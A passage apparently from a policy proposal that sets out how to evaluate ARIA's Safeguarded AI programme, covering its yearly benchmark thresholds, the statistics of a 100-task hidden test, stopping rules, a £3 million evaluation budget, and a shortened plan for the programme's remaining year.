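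| 3 | Second comparison; check forecasts | Lead is at least 10 points | Lead is smaller | No lead at all in years 2 and 3 | £0.6m |
| 4 | Third comparison; look for outside users | Lead is at least 10 points and two outside organizations use the results in live systems | Only one of these is true | Neither is true | £0.6m |
| 5 | Final comparison; follow up all applicants; publish the data | Both year-4 conditions still hold, which would justify a successor program | There are users but no lead, which would justify paying only for maintenance | There are neither users nor a lead | £0.7m |

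A hundred tasks are enough to make these thresholds fairly reliable. Suppose the toolkit solves an average of 20 tasks that the other tools can't and fails on an average of five that they can, for a true lead of 15 points. Its measured lead would fall below 10 points by chance in about one year in eight. A toolkit with no true advantage, averaging 12.5 tasks of each kind, would reach 10 points about 3 percent of the time.

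The year-3 stopping rule is deliberately lenient. It would almost never end a program with a true lead of 15 points, but it would stop a worthless one only about 29 percent of the time, because such programs often show a small lead by chance. A worthless program that survived would usually have to change its plan and would then need to find real users by year 4.

The toolkit comparison can't show whether ARIA chose the right teams. To judge that, the evaluator would also follow applicants who narrowly missed an award, but eight teams in each group are too few for a reliable average. Even if six of the eight funded teams got verified software into use and only two of the eight rejected teams did, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 13 percent of the time. The rejected teams would be more useful as case studies of how much time, if any, ARIA had saved.

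A program that also modeled physical systems would need a different hidden test. A grid operator could withhold a year of records, and the evaluator would check how often real events fell outside the range the world model allowed. A single such event could invalidate a guarantee, even if the proof was correct.

The evaluation would cost £3 million, about 5 percent of a £59 million program. Writing the tasks would cost £1 million, running the tests £0.9 million, red-teaming £0.6 million, and the forecasts, interviews and reports £0.5 million. The total is far more than ARIA paid Technopolis for its survey. But ARIA has already budgeted £2 million to £3 million for the red team in its cybersecurity work alone, and some of the testing could overlap with that work.

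An outside panel should control the tasks and publish the thresholds before the first award. The program director could override a threshold if they published the reason at the time.

Safeguarded AI has about a year left, so ARIA can no longer follow the whole plan. It could still run one comparison in early 2027 and another before the cybersecurity projects end that November, for about £1.2 million. It could also publish, with the applicants' permission, any forecasts that the machine-learning teams prepared in 2025. Those forecasts would show how much of the progress since then these experts had expected to happen without ARIA.
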